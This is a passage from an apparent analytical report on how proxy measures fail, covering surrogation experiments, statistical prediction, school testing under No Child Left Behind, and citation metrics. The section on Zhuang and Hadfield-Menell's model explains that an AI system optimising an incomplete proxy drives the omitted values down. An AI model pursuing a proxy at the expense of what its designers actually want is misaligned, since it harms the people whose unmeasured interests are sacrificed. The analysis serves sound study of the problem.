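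The tendency these managers showed has also appeared without a bonus to earn, after experimenters took the incentive away, and even when chasing the measure would have cost participants money. *Surrogation*, the abstract of a research seminar at the Erasmus Research Institute of Management in Rotterdam, reports that the presence of a measure was enough to produce the tendency, with no pay attached.

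Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, tested pay and workplace culture in one experiment. Eighty online workers read a short case and made decisions as managers. Akinyele randomly assigned each of them either a fixed fee or performance-based pay, and a company that valued either control or flexibility. Surrogation was significantly higher under performance-based pay. Culture made no significant difference, but with about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

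Other experiments looked for remedies. Choi, Hecht and Tayler found in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) that managers surrogated less if they had helped to choose the strategy. To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not help. The result is relevant to the dean who reads the "teaching quality" column but had no part in deciding what the department meant by the term. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023) reports that building flexibility into the measurement system helped, but only when the business environment was changing quickly and the investment decisions carried opportunity costs.

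The usual example outside the laboratory is Wells Fargo, the American bank whose employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. Michael Harris and Bill Tayler, in an article carried by the NZ Herald, argue that the bank's strategy was to build long-term relationships, and that it lost sight of this by tracking how many products each customer held. Surrogation may well describe the managers who came to speak of cross-selling as the strategy, but it poorly describes an employee who secretly opened an account to meet a quota, since that employee can hardly have believed the customer would be pleased. Sales targets and the pressure to meet them are enough to explain that behaviour, which caused most of the damage.

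Surrogation could explain how people go from underweighting evidence to removing it. A manager who thinks of the survey score as customer satisfaction itself has no reason to pay for interviews that would check the score. An experiment to test this would have to let managers decide which evidence to keep paying for.

### The case for the formula

Seventy years of research on prediction suggest that following the number is often a better policy than considering the whole case, even though it has looked like a mistake so far in this report.

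In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared forecasts about people made by an expert, who weighs everything and forms a judgment, with forecasts made by a clerk applying a fixed rule to recorded facts. He found between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he counted, that compared the two methods on outcomes such as success in training, reoffending and recovery from mental illness. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the expert or better.

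William Grove and colleagues (2000) extended the comparison of rules and experts to 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*. Rules were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate. Experience did not remove the rules' advantage, and experts did worse relative to the rules when they had interviewed the person.

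When a rule and an expert perform equally well, the rule is still the better choice in practice, because it costs less and anyone can inspect it. When experts do worse, it is partly because they are inconsistent. An expert may judge the same file differently on Monday morning and Friday afternoon, while a rule always produces the same result from the same facts.

The formulas do not even have to be good ones, as Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one of his examples, the admissions committee's ratings of psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon correlated at only 0.19 with the ratings their teachers gave them some years later. Dawes put the students' test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of their undergraduate college on a common scale and added them up with equal weights.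 The total correlated at 0.48 with the teachers' ratings. Weights fitted statistically reached only 0.38 when applied to new students, because the sample was too small to estimate them well.

Equal weights do so well because sums of related quantities are not very sensitive to their weights. Suppose the best available prediction of how a lecturer's students will do next year gives a visitor's verdict twice the weight of the survey average. Suppose also that both are on the same scale and correlate with each other at 0.3. The correlation between the ideal score, 2V + S, and the equal-weight score, V + S, is then

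(2 + 1 + 3 × 0.3) / √[(4 + 1 + 4 × 0.3)(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.3)] = 3.9 / √(6.2 × 2.6) ≈ 0.97.

Getting the weights wrong makes almost no difference here. But if the department drops the visits and keeps only the survey, the correlation with the ideal score falls to 1.6 / √6.2, or about 0.64.

Dawes's result therefore supports pruning less than it first appears to, because it mostly favours adding up several rough indicators by rule rather than discarding all but one. His formulas beat the experts at combining information, but people still had to choose which facts to include and, for college quality, to rate them. The department in the teaching review gave up its visits and interviews partly because nobody could say how to weigh them against the survey. Dawes's evidence suggests it could have combined all three with crude weights and done nearly as well as with the right ones.

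### More recent comparisons

Newer studies support the general result and clarify its limits. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) pooled studies in which employers or colleges had the same kinds of information about candidates and combined it either by rule or by judgment. Predictions made by rule correlated with job performance at 0.44, and predictions made by judgment at 0.28.

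Expert judgments can still be excellent inputs. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) compared common hiring methods in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers on a set scale, had the highest average correlation with job performance, at 0.42. The correlation was 0.31 for cognitive ability tests and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. An employer who kept the ability test but dropped structured interviews because they seemed subjective would lose the better predictor.

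*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) compared an algorithm with New York City judges, who decide whether defendants go home or to jail while they await trial. The researchers trained the algorithm on past cases and estimated that using its rankings could cut pretrial crime, which they defined to include failing to appear in court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime.

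Letting experts see a formula's answer and then make the final decision is a compromise that may give worse results than using the formula alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The combination tended to help when the people were more accurate than the system and to hurt when they were less accurate. Meehl had allowed for exceptions, such as a man who goes to the cinema every week but has just broken his leg. A formula based on his habits will get this week wrong, and anyone who knows about the leg should overrule it. But experts believe they have found such exceptions far more often than they really have.

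### What the formula needs

All these comparisons depend on an outcome that both sides accept and that someone can observe later, such as whether a parolee reoffends. Without such an outcome, researchers could not have found that the formula was more accurate. Someone also has to check the formula against that outcome, preferably on cases not used to build it.

Even good examples meet these conditions imperfectly. In Dawes's graduate school, the outcome was a later rating by teachers, which is itself a judgment, and nobody could observe how rejected applicants would have done. Kleinberg and colleagues similarly could not observe whether jailed defendants would have missed court dates if released. To address this, they used the fact that some judges release many more people than others, although cases are assigned to judges largely by chance. They also had to consider whether judges were pursuing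 aims that the algorithm left out. A fair comparison took a great deal of work even with hundreds of thousands of cases and fairly clear outcomes.

A formula also works only if the relationship it relies on lasts. Patients have little reason to change their answers on a questionnaire to suit a forecasting rule, but lecturers whose promotion depends on their survey average have a reason to try to raise it. Goodhart's law then applies, and the formula's accuracy on old records is not enough to show how well it will predict in future.

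These conditions are often missing where people allege pruning. Some goals have no separate outcome to check. For example, there is no agreed way to observe theory of mind that could settle whether the Eyes Test or an experienced clinician assesses it more accurately. The outcome of research may take decades to appear, and peer reviewers disagree too often for other scientists' judgment to be a reliable substitute. In other cases, the outcome is known only after the decision, as when OpenAI released its GPT-4o update in 2025 because of good test results, despite some expert testers' misgivings.

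Sometimes the conditions are missing because someone pruned them. A department that once compared its survey ratings with students' results in the next course had the evidence that would justify trusting the survey over its visitors. If it stops making the comparison, the survey may still be more accurate, but the department can no longer cite Meehl's findings to say so, because those findings concern formulas that somebody had tested.

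A lack of outcome data is no reason to trust the experts over the number, either. The classroom visitors have no record of success, and the studies give good reason to suspect that their confidence exceeds their accuracy. Where an outcome exists but nobody has collected it, the department should keep both the visits and the survey for a few years, record each separately, and compare them with how the students do. If the visits and survey together predict student results no better than the survey alone, the department can reasonably drop the visits.

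## What happens to whatever a score leaves out: a model and the record of school testing

A forecasting formula can leave out a lot and still predict well, as long as nobody is trying to raise the forecast. Leaving things out is riskier when people's pay or jobs depend on the result. A lecturer who needs a better survey average has limited time and may take it from work the survey does not cover. A mathematical model shows what happens if people pursue the score as far as they can, and the history of American school testing shows how far they went in practice.

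### A score that covers part of the goal

The model comes from a computer science paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which considers a designer who gives an AI system an incomplete list of what the designer wants. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, applies it to any goal that people pursue through a simplified measure, such as education through test scores.

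In the model, n features of the world matter, and each has a numerical level. A true utility function, u, combines all n features into one figure for how good things are. The proxy combines only k of them, where k is smaller than n. Each feature has a minimum level, and raising any feature uses part of a shared budget. A person or a machine then keeps adjusting the features to raise the proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if this process settles at the highest proxy the budget allows, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. To see why, suppose the process has settled there, but one missing feature, z, is still above its floor. The proxy does not depend on z, so lowering z a little frees some of the budget without changing the proxy. Using that budget to increase a feature in the proxy raises the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that it was already at its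 highest.

This can happen without anyone wanting z to fall. The theorem also gives no timescale, so z could take a week or a century to reach its floor, and could rise for a while first.

The model fits best when a score measures some parts of a goal and omits the rest, as when automated tests check whether code works but not whether other programmers can maintain it. Neth calls such a score a subset proxy. The theorem also applies to scores that only correlate with the goal, but the result is worse. If people care only about x but reward y because the two usually rise together, the score omits x itself, and full optimisation drives x to its lowest possible value.

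### Pruning the score one quality at a time

Suppose that good teaching has three equally important qualities: clear lectures (x), useful feedback (y) and help outside class (z). The true value of a lecturer's work is x + y + z. Each extra point costs twice as much effort as the one before, no quality can fall below 0, and the lecturer has 24 units of effort to spend:

2^x + 2^y + 2^z ≤ 24

The table shows where lecturers end up if they raise the department's score as far as they can.

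| Qualities in the score | Lectures (x) | Feedback (y) | Help (z) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Lectures and feedback | 3.52 | 3.52 | 0 | 7.05 |
| Lectures only | 4.46 | 0 | 0 | 4.46 |

When the department drops z, lecturers stop helping students outside class, which frees seven units of effort. But improving lectures and feedback further takes a lot of effort, so those seven units raise each by only about half a point. Students lose three points of help in exchange for a total gain of about one point in lectures and feedback.

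The department's own records would show progress, even though the true value of the teaching has halved. After the department drops z, the score for lectures and feedback rises from 6 to 7.05. After it drops feedback too, the score for lectures rises from 3.52 to 4.46.

These losses depend on how much the dropped quality matters. If help outside class counted for only a tenth as much as each of the others, the best possible total would be about 7.048 with z in the score and 7.047 without it, so dropping z would be sensible if measuring it took any noticeable effort.

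### When the result is worse than the starting point

Optimizing a score may still leave people better off than before, even if it pushes the features the score leaves out to their lowest possible levels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for conditions under which such optimization must eventually leave people worse off.

One example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They score only revenue and engagement, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure. In a simulation, overall utility rose, levelled off and then fell. It ended below its starting level no matter which two of the four aims were scored.

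Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any level we name, provided that the floor of a missing feature is low enough and a general compactness condition holds. The condition is that, ignoring the floors, the states that the budget allows and that have at least a chosen level of utility form a closed and bounded set, whatever level we choose. Roughly, this means nobody can keep moving in one direction without either breaking the budget or pushing utility below the chosen level.

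Neth objects that this last proviso makes the result weaker than it sounds. In his example, only x and y matter, utility is x + y, the budget is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither feature can fall below 0, so compactness holds. If the world starts with both features at 2, utility is 4. Maximising x alone drives y to 0 and raises both x and utility to about 4.25. That is far below the maximum utility of 6.64, but slightly better than doing nothing.

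The floor prevents a worse outcome here. If y could fall to −3, utility would end at about 1.3, and if y could fall to −10, utility would end at about −5.7. The theorem applies when the floors are low enough, but actual floors may be higher than that.

Neth also argues that compactness excludes too much, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. Suppose we convert x + y to a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how it ranks the states. Maximising x still leads to the same poor outcome, but compactness no longer holds. A condition that depends on the choice of scale in this way cannot explain proxy failure.

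He proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one missing feature is above its floor. Maximising the proxy then cannot produce the best outcome.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one missing feature is above its floor now, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its floor is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are today.

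In the example that starts with both features at 2, Minimal Balance holds but Actual Balance does not, because utility can reach 4.25 even with y at 0. If both features start at 3, utility is already 6, so Actual Balance holds too and maximising x does harm. The results differ because the first starting point uses only eight of the 20 units in the budget, which leaves plenty of room to raise x before y has to fall. An organisation that is performing badly may therefore benefit from a crude target that would damage one performing well.

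Neth judges whether a proxy is worth having by comparing the utility lost by maximising it with the utility lost to the work of measuring and pursuing everything that matters. In the two-feature example, maximising x yields about 2.4 points less than the best possible outcome (6.64 minus 4.25). The proxy is the better choice if the work of pursuing true utility directly would take away more than that.

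### Changing the score or stopping early

One remedy is to keep changing what the score covers. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as its marginal effect on utility divided by its marginal cost, which is roughly how much utility would rise if one more unit of the budget went to that feature. At each stage, the designer scores only the most and least sensitive features and holds the others constant. They prove that repeating this leads to the best feasible outcome.

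This could reverse the damage in the teaching example. Lectures start at 4.46, and feedback and help start at 0. The department first scores lectures and feedback, and the total rises to 7.05. Next it scores lectures and help while holding feedback constant, and the total rises to 8.81. Scoring feedback and help then raises it to 8.94, and further rounds bring it closer to 9.

Neth points out that this remedy requires the difficult measurements that people used a proxy to avoid. Every feature has to be measurable when its turn comes. Calculating sensitivity also requires knowing how much each feature contributes to true utility. Someone has to hold the unscored features constant, possibly without being able to observe them. The proof also relies on compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a version that lets the unscored features change, but it works only if the system wastes nothing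 and moves slowly enough for people to revise the score in time.

Neth's less demanding remedy is to pursue the best available proxy, stop as soon as things get worse overall, and look for a better one. This only requires knowing whether true utility is rising or falling. In his example, x can rise from 2 to 4 while y stays at 2, which brings utility to 6. After that, raising x by another quarter point reduces y to 0. Someone who stopped when utility began to fall would keep most of the benefit.

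Stopping early does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, since utility may fall from the start. The harm may also appear years later, or have a different cause, such as a recession. An organisation may be legally bound to continue even after people notice the harm. Pruning makes stopping early harder, because people often drop the evidence they would have needed to see that they should stop. The department that gave up classroom visits can no longer see whether it is improving survey ratings by making something else worse.

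### Why a fixed salary can beat a bonus

An organisation can also keep an incomplete score but attach weaker incentives to it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strongly an employer should reward measured work when the same employee also does work that nobody can measure. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the basic skills on the test.

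Suppose that a test measures basic skills but not higher-order thinking. In simplified notation, the best bonus rate is

a = (B₁ − dB₂) / (1 + rσ²K)

Here B₁ is the value of an extra hour spent teaching basic skills, and B₂ is the value of an extra hour spent teaching thinking skills. Each extra hour on basic skills displaces d hours on thinking skills. The denominator reduces the bonus further if the teacher dislikes uncertain pay (r) and the test is noisy (σ²). K depends on how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome.

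If we ignore risk and set B₁ at 10 and B₂ at 8, the best rate is 10 when neither kind of teaching affects the other. If each hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking skills, the best rate falls to 6. If each hour on basic skills instead makes thinking skills easier to teach, so that the teacher spends an extra quarter of an hour on them, the best rate rises to 12. Whether to reward a partial score therefore depends heavily on whether the measured and unmeasured work compete or support each other.

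Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best bonus is sometimes zero. In their example, a building contractor can divide effort freely between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and work such as attention to detail, which the customer cannot. They assume that the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, and that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and divide it as the customer asks. Any bonus for speed makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the contractor than an hour spent on detail, so the contractor puts all the effort into speed. A fixed fee is then better, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

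This result assumes that people will do some good work without a bonus, which is reasonable for many teachers. The assumption is absent from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the system pursues only its proxy.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one employee could do the easily measured tasks for a large bonus while another does the rest for a salary. A school might have different teachers cover basic skills and higher-order thinking, although that would not help much if pupils learn best when the two are taught together.

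### Teaching time under No Child Left Behind

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 attached serious consequences to a partial score across the United States. It required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 (about age eight) to grade 8, and at least once in high school. States had to rate every school on the results. Schools that received federal money for disadvantaged pupils and kept missing their targets faced increasingly severe sanctions, which could include replacing the staff.

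The ratings covered far less than schools teach. The Act shows what can happen to subjects that a score leaves out, but it is not a clear case of successive pruning, because the ratings were narrow from the start.

The Center on Education Policy's *Instructional Time in Elementary Schools* (2008) reports a national survey of 349 school districts. Since the Act took effect, 62% of districts had increased the time their elementary schools spent on English, mathematics or both, and 44% of all districts had also cut time for something else. The minutes in the table are averages for districts that reported a change.

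| Subject or period | Share of all districts reporting the change | Minutes a week before | Minutes a week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58% added time | 378 | 520 |
| Mathematics | 45% added time | 264 | 352 |
| Social studies | 36% cut time | 239 | 164 |
| Science | 28% cut time | 226 | 152 |
| Recess | 20% cut time | 184 | 144 |
| Art and music | 16% cut time | 154 | 100 |
| Physical education | 9% cut time | 115 | 75 |

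As the model predicts, some districts cut time for untested subjects, but they usually removed only about a third of a subject's time. Most districts did not report any such cuts.

The survey relied on officials' reports of how timetables had changed over five years and had no comparison group, so on its own it cannot show that the Act caused the changes. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) provides better evidence. About 30 states already had similar systems of testing and sanctions before the Act, and Dee and Jacob compared changes in those states with changes in states where such a system was new. They also found that teachers moved time from social studies and science to the tested subjects, particularly reading.

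The shift in teaching time, however, is clearer evidence that schools neglected untested subjects than that it harmed pupils. A pupil who reads about the American Revolution in an English lesson may still learn some history, and a lost social studies lesson may not have been a good one.

### Rising scores and independent tests

Schools can also raise a test score without improving what pupils know. The Harvard testing expert Daniel Koretz looked for this by comparing scores on state tests with scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test given to a sample of pupils. Teachers have little reason to prepare pupils for NAEP, because its results have no consequences for their schools. If pupils have become better readers, their scores should rise on both tests.

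In Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state's high-stakes test between 1992 and 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP. Koretz told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus". He described a similar pattern in Texas in the 1990s, where minority pupils gained much more on the state test than on NAEP, though their state gains were large. Both cases came before No Child Left Behind, but the state tests had consequences for schools similar to those under the law.

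Later gaps were smaller. Two studies covering the 1990s and 2003–2005 found that state scores rose faster than NAEP scores by an average of about 0.08 standard deviations over two years. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared 628 pairs of two-year changes between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years, and found an average gap of about 0.05 standard deviations. Since 2015, state tests have shown an average gain of 0.04, while NAEP has shown an average fall of 0.01.

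The gap may have causes other than teaching to the test. State tests may cover the state's curriculum more closely than NAEP does, so pupils may really have improved on material that NAEP barely covers. Cheating and the exclusion of weak pupils could also contribute. reardon and colleagues leave the causes open.

They also found that an inflated score can still be useful. State tests cover nearly every pupil, while NAEP results come from samples and are noisy. After the researchers adjusted for the average gap and for the part of each state's trend that NAEP does not share, state results predicted the true NAEP change since 2015 with a typical error of 0.025 standard deviations, compared with 0.046 for NAEP's own estimate. But they could make this correction only because they had years of NAEP results to compare with the state tests, which they would have lacked if the country had pruned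 NAEP to save money.

Test designers might also be able to build the check into the test itself. The US education department's Institute of Education Sciences describes a project to develop "self-monitoring" assessments, in which some questions are used to audit the rest. If a school improves much more on predictable questions than on the audit questions, its gains are probably inflated. This comparison would give schools some of the warning that Neth's early-stopping remedy needs, at least for the tested subjects.

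### Real gains in mathematics

Because state scores can be inflated, Dee and Jacob used NAEP to judge whether the Act had improved learning. They compared each state's results after 2002 with its own earlier trend, and checked whether states new to this kind of accountability had improved more than the others. By 2007, the Act had raised fourth-grade mathematics scores by 7.2 points (0.23 standard deviations), about a quarter of the gap between Black and white pupils in 2000. The share of fourth graders reaching NAEP's "basic" level rose by ten percentage points, from 64%.

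For eighth graders, the estimated gain in mathematics was 0.10 standard deviations, too uncertain to rule out chance. Dee and Jacob found no consistent improvement in reading, even though reading had gained the most teaching time. Extra time alone therefore does not explain the pattern of results.

States did not adopt their earlier systems at random, so something else could have changed in the newly affected states at the same time. Dee and Jacob found almost no such differences in poverty, income, employment or public school enrolment. Mathematics scores in public schools also rose relative to those in Catholic schools, which the Act hardly affected. The gain in fourth-grade mathematics is fairly convincing evidence that rewarding a partial score can improve what that score measures, not only the score itself.

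A partial score can leave out pupils as well as subjects. The Act's ratings counted how many pupils reached a proficiency standard, so a school gained little from helping pupils far above or far below it. Dee and Jacob cite a Chicago study in which scores rose for pupils near the standard but stayed the same or fell for the weakest. In their own analysis of national results, however, Dee and Jacob found no harm to the strongest or weakest pupils. Fourth-grade mathematics scores rose across the whole range, and somewhat more among low achievers.

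### Where schools depart from the model

The model has a fixed budget, but schools got more money. Dee and Jacob estimate that the Act increased annual spending by $570 per pupil, or 6.8%, without a matching increase in federal funding. Some of the improvement in mathematics may have come from that money rather than from neglecting other subjects. The hours in a school week are harder to increase, which may be why the clearest losses were in teaching time for other subjects.

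Some schools probably had unused capacity too. Supporters of accountability argued that many schools, especially those serving disadvantaged pupils, lacked focus and had weak incentives to improve. If the supporters were right, these schools resembled Neth's example with both features at 2 and could improve in mathematics before having to give up anything valuable.

In the model, x and z compete for the same budget, but learning one subject can also help with another. A child who reads better can learn more from a science book. Dee and Jacob cite a national study in which pupils' reading and science scores on low-stakes tests rose by up to 0.07 standard deviations when their school was close to the line between meeting and missing its targets. The ratings did not count science, so a simple version of the model would have predicted a fall in science scores. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula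 is consistent with the result because it allows work on one task to make another easier.

Schools also did not do everything they could to raise their ratings. Many teachers care about history and music whether or not those subjects are tested, and parents would object if they disappeared. These pressures keep the time spent on them well above zero. But the pressures may weaken if new teachers and parents come to see the reduced time as normal, so a survey five years after the Act cannot rule out further cuts.

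The model also assumes a true utility function that sets the worth of each feature. For schools, there is no agreed way to weigh a gain of 0.23 standard deviations in fourth-grade mathematics against a loss of 75 minutes a week of social studies in about a third of districts. Someone who thinks early mathematics matters most could reasonably call the Act a success on this evidence, while someone who cares more about civic knowledge would first want to know what pupils had stopped learning.

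## Citation counts and the assessment of research

A state's school test scores can be checked against NAEP, but research has no comparable independent test. A hiring committee that wants to know whether each applicant's work is sound, original and important has to read it. If 200 people apply for a post and each has written 20 papers, spending two hours on each paper would take 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work.

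The committee therefore relies on judgments that other people have already made. Referees read each paper before publication, so the journal's name becomes evidence about the paper. Other scientists then cite the paper or ignore it, so its citation count becomes evidence of its importance. To compare applicants, someone reduces each person's counts to a single figure and sorts the list. The committee may then rank 200 people without having read any of their work.

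In *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure evaluations* (2019), McKiernan and colleagues examined promotion rules at universities in the United States and Canada. The rules at 40% of the research-intensive universities mentioned the impact factor or a closely related term, and most of those universities encouraged its use.

### The impact factor and the h-index

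A journal's impact factor for 2025 is the number of citations made that year to anything the journal published in 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of articles and reviews it published in those two years. A journal with 1,000 such citations and 200 articles has an impact factor of 5.0. But if ten of those articles received 600 of the citations, the other 190 averaged about two each. Citations are unevenly distributed in real journals too. Larivière and colleagues (2016) looked at 11 journals in *A simple proposal for the publication of journal citation distributions* and found that in most of them, roughly 65% to 75% of the articles had fewer citations than the journal's impact factor.

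The result also depends on what counts as an article. If the database reclassified 100 of the journal's short commentaries as articles, the same 1,000 citations would give an impact factor of 3.3. *Proxy failures in practice* (Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues, 2024), a commentary published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, points out that that journal's own impact factor would fall if the database counted commentaries as full articles.

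The h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005, measures a person instead of a journal. It is the largest number h such that the person has h papers with at least h citations each. Someone whose papers have 50, 18, 7, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4, because at least four papers have four or more citations, but fewer than five have five or more. Someone with one paper cited 3,000 times and three papers cited four times each also has an h-index of 4.

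| What is left out | Journal impact factor | h-index |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Citations to a flawed paper count in full | The same |
| Individual contribution | Every paper in the journal gets the same figure | Every author gets full credit for every paper |
| Exceptional work | A few famous papers raise the figure for all the others | A paper with 3,000 citations may count no more than one with four |
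| Time | Only papers from the previous two years count | The index hardly ever falls, which favours long careers |
| Field | Fields with long reference lists get higher figures | The same |

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, attribute the popularity of the h-index largely to its convenience. It is a single number that anyone can interpret, it works at any career stage, and nobody has to choose thresholds or weights. These features make the index easy to use and understand, but none of them concerns how well it tracks the quality of research.

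### A weakening link with scientific awards

Koltun and Hafner tested the h-index against the judgment of other scientists, as reflected in awards such as Nobel Prizes and membership of national academies. They took 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics), reconstructed their citation records year by year, and ranked them by h-index and by number of awards. They calculated how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. About three-quarters had no awards, so the result depends mainly on whether the h-index placed the other quarter near the top.

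In physics, the correlation stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010 and then fell to 0.00 by 2019. Meanwhile, the average number of coauthors on these physicists' papers rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019. Large experiments such as those at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, list everyone in the collaboration on every paper, so thousands of people can share a very high h-index.

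Koltun and Hafner also tested a version called h-frac, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating the index. If 3,000 people together write 100 papers with 300 citations each, they each have an h-index of 100 from those papers but an h-frac of 0, because each person's share is a tenth of a citation per paper. The table gives averages across all four fields and two citation databases.

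| Correlation with awards | h-index | h-frac |
|---|---|---|
| Awards held in 1989 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Awards held in 2019 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Awards held five years later, ranking from 2004 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Awards held five years later, ranking from 2014 | 0.24 | 0.33 |

The number of authors is printed on every paper, so the h-index omits something that would have been easy to include.

Very large collaborations explain only part of the decline in the h-index's correlation with awards. The h-index still lost much of that correlation when Koltun and Hafner excluded everyone who averaged more than 100 coauthors per paper. The sample could also have affected the trend, because it consisted of researchers who were highly cited by 2020, many of whom had barely started their careers in 1989. But h-frac's correlation with awards held steady in the same sample, so the choice of researchers cannot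 easily explain why the two measures differed.

Awards are also a proxy for good research, and prize committees may look at citations. But if committees had come to rely more on the h-index, its correlation with awards should have risen.

The fall came after the h-index became popular, but none of this evidence shows that using the index caused it. The large physics collaborations would probably have listed all their members anyway, which would make their part of the fall an open failure. Outside such collaborations, scientists may have added one another's names to papers to improve their records, or they may have worked in larger teams. Comparing countries where promotion depends on the h-index with countries where it does not would help separate these explanations.

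Lozano, Larivière and Gingras (2012) found in *The weakening relationship between the Impact Factor and papers' citations in the digital age* that since 1990 a journal's impact factor had also become a poorer guide to how often its individual papers are cited. They suggest a harmless cause: scientists now search for papers online instead of reading particular journals from cover to cover.

### How competition can change research without cheating

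Scientists do not have to game a measure for competition to pull their work away from its goal. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, shows how this could happen in a computer model, usually with 100 competitors. Each has a way of working, represented by an angle θ. At 0° a person works purely for the proxy, and at a larger angle γ purely for the goal. With effort e, the person produces

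proxy value = e cos θ

goal value = e cos(γ − θ)

Suppose γ is 45°, a useful but imperfect proxy. A scientist who works purely for the goal with an effort of 10 produces a goal value of 10 and a proxy value of 7.1. A colleague who works purely for the proxy with the same effort produces a goal value of 7.1 and a proxy value of 10. To match the colleague's proxy value, the first scientist has to raise effort to 14.1, which doubles the cost because cost in the model rises with the square of effort.

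In each round, people adjust their effort according to their rank and, in some versions, how much they care about the goal. Some low scorers on the proxy then leave, and newcomers copy the working habits of high scorers. Smaldino and McElreath had already shown in *The natural selection of bad science* (2016) that such copying can spread careless methods even if no scientist changes methods to get ahead.

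In Braganza's model, competition drew out more effort and kept talented people in the system. When nobody cared about the goal for its own sake, the first 100 rounds went best with moderate competition, in which about 60% of people fell below the threshold for safety. With fiercer competition, many people gave up, especially those whose work best served the goal.

When people cared about the goal, they drifted toward the proxy but stopped before pursuing it exclusively. They stopped at about the same point whether competition was mild or intense, but got there faster when it was intense. Braganza calls this lock-in. People value the goal and know they are serving it poorly, but anyone who changes alone risks losing their place. By this account, a university that makes hiring less competitive only slows the drift. To move the stopping point, it needs a better proxy or scientists who care more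 about the goal.

Braganza did not fit the model to data on scientists, so it is an argument about what could happen. It assumes that some practices raise the proxy at the goal's expense, and it cannot show how common those practices are. An earlier version, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (Braganza, 2019), explains that most of the damage falls on the parts of a goal that are hard to quantify, so much of the evidence comes from interviews, editorials and surveys.

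### Who gains from an inflated number

Some people benefit from leaving a bad measure in place. Watve (2024), in *Proxy failure in academia*, uses the term proxy complementarity for cases where several parties benefit from the same proxy and reinforce one another's dependence on it. Journals gain prestige when their papers attract citations, and researchers gain when they publish in prestigious journals, so an editor who asks for more references to the journal and an author who adds them both benefit. A referee may also press for citations, and the author may add them to get the paper accepted. Universities and funders also gain, because they can appear to evaluate researchers without paying anyone to read their work.

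Citations can also reinforce themselves without any such bargain. Kapeller and colleagues explain that large research fields attract more researchers, who produce more citations. Evaluators then use those citations to judge people, departments and journals, which makes the large fields even more visible and attractive. This puts small fields at a disadvantage from the start, even when they have a promising new idea.

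Competition between journals puts some restraint on inflating impact factors, because one journal's inflated figure harms its rivals. Clarivate, which publishes impact factors, also withholds them from some journals with abnormal citation patterns. But a few extra references in each paper are hard to distinguish from ordinary scholarship.

Watve uses a second term, proxy exploitation, for cases where an outside party profits from a proxy that people in the field depend on. His main example is commercial publishing, where prestigious journals often charge authors more. Kapeller and colleagues put scientific publishers' profit margins at 20% to 40%, well above those in other industries, and note that researchers supply manuscripts and peer review without payment.

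Kapeller and colleagues use these profits to warn against assuming that every bad proxy involves a vicious circle. People often treat profit as a sign that a firm performs well, but publishers' profits owe much to public subsidy, copyright and unpaid work. Profit was a poor measure of publishers' value to society from the beginning, which makes this an open failure.

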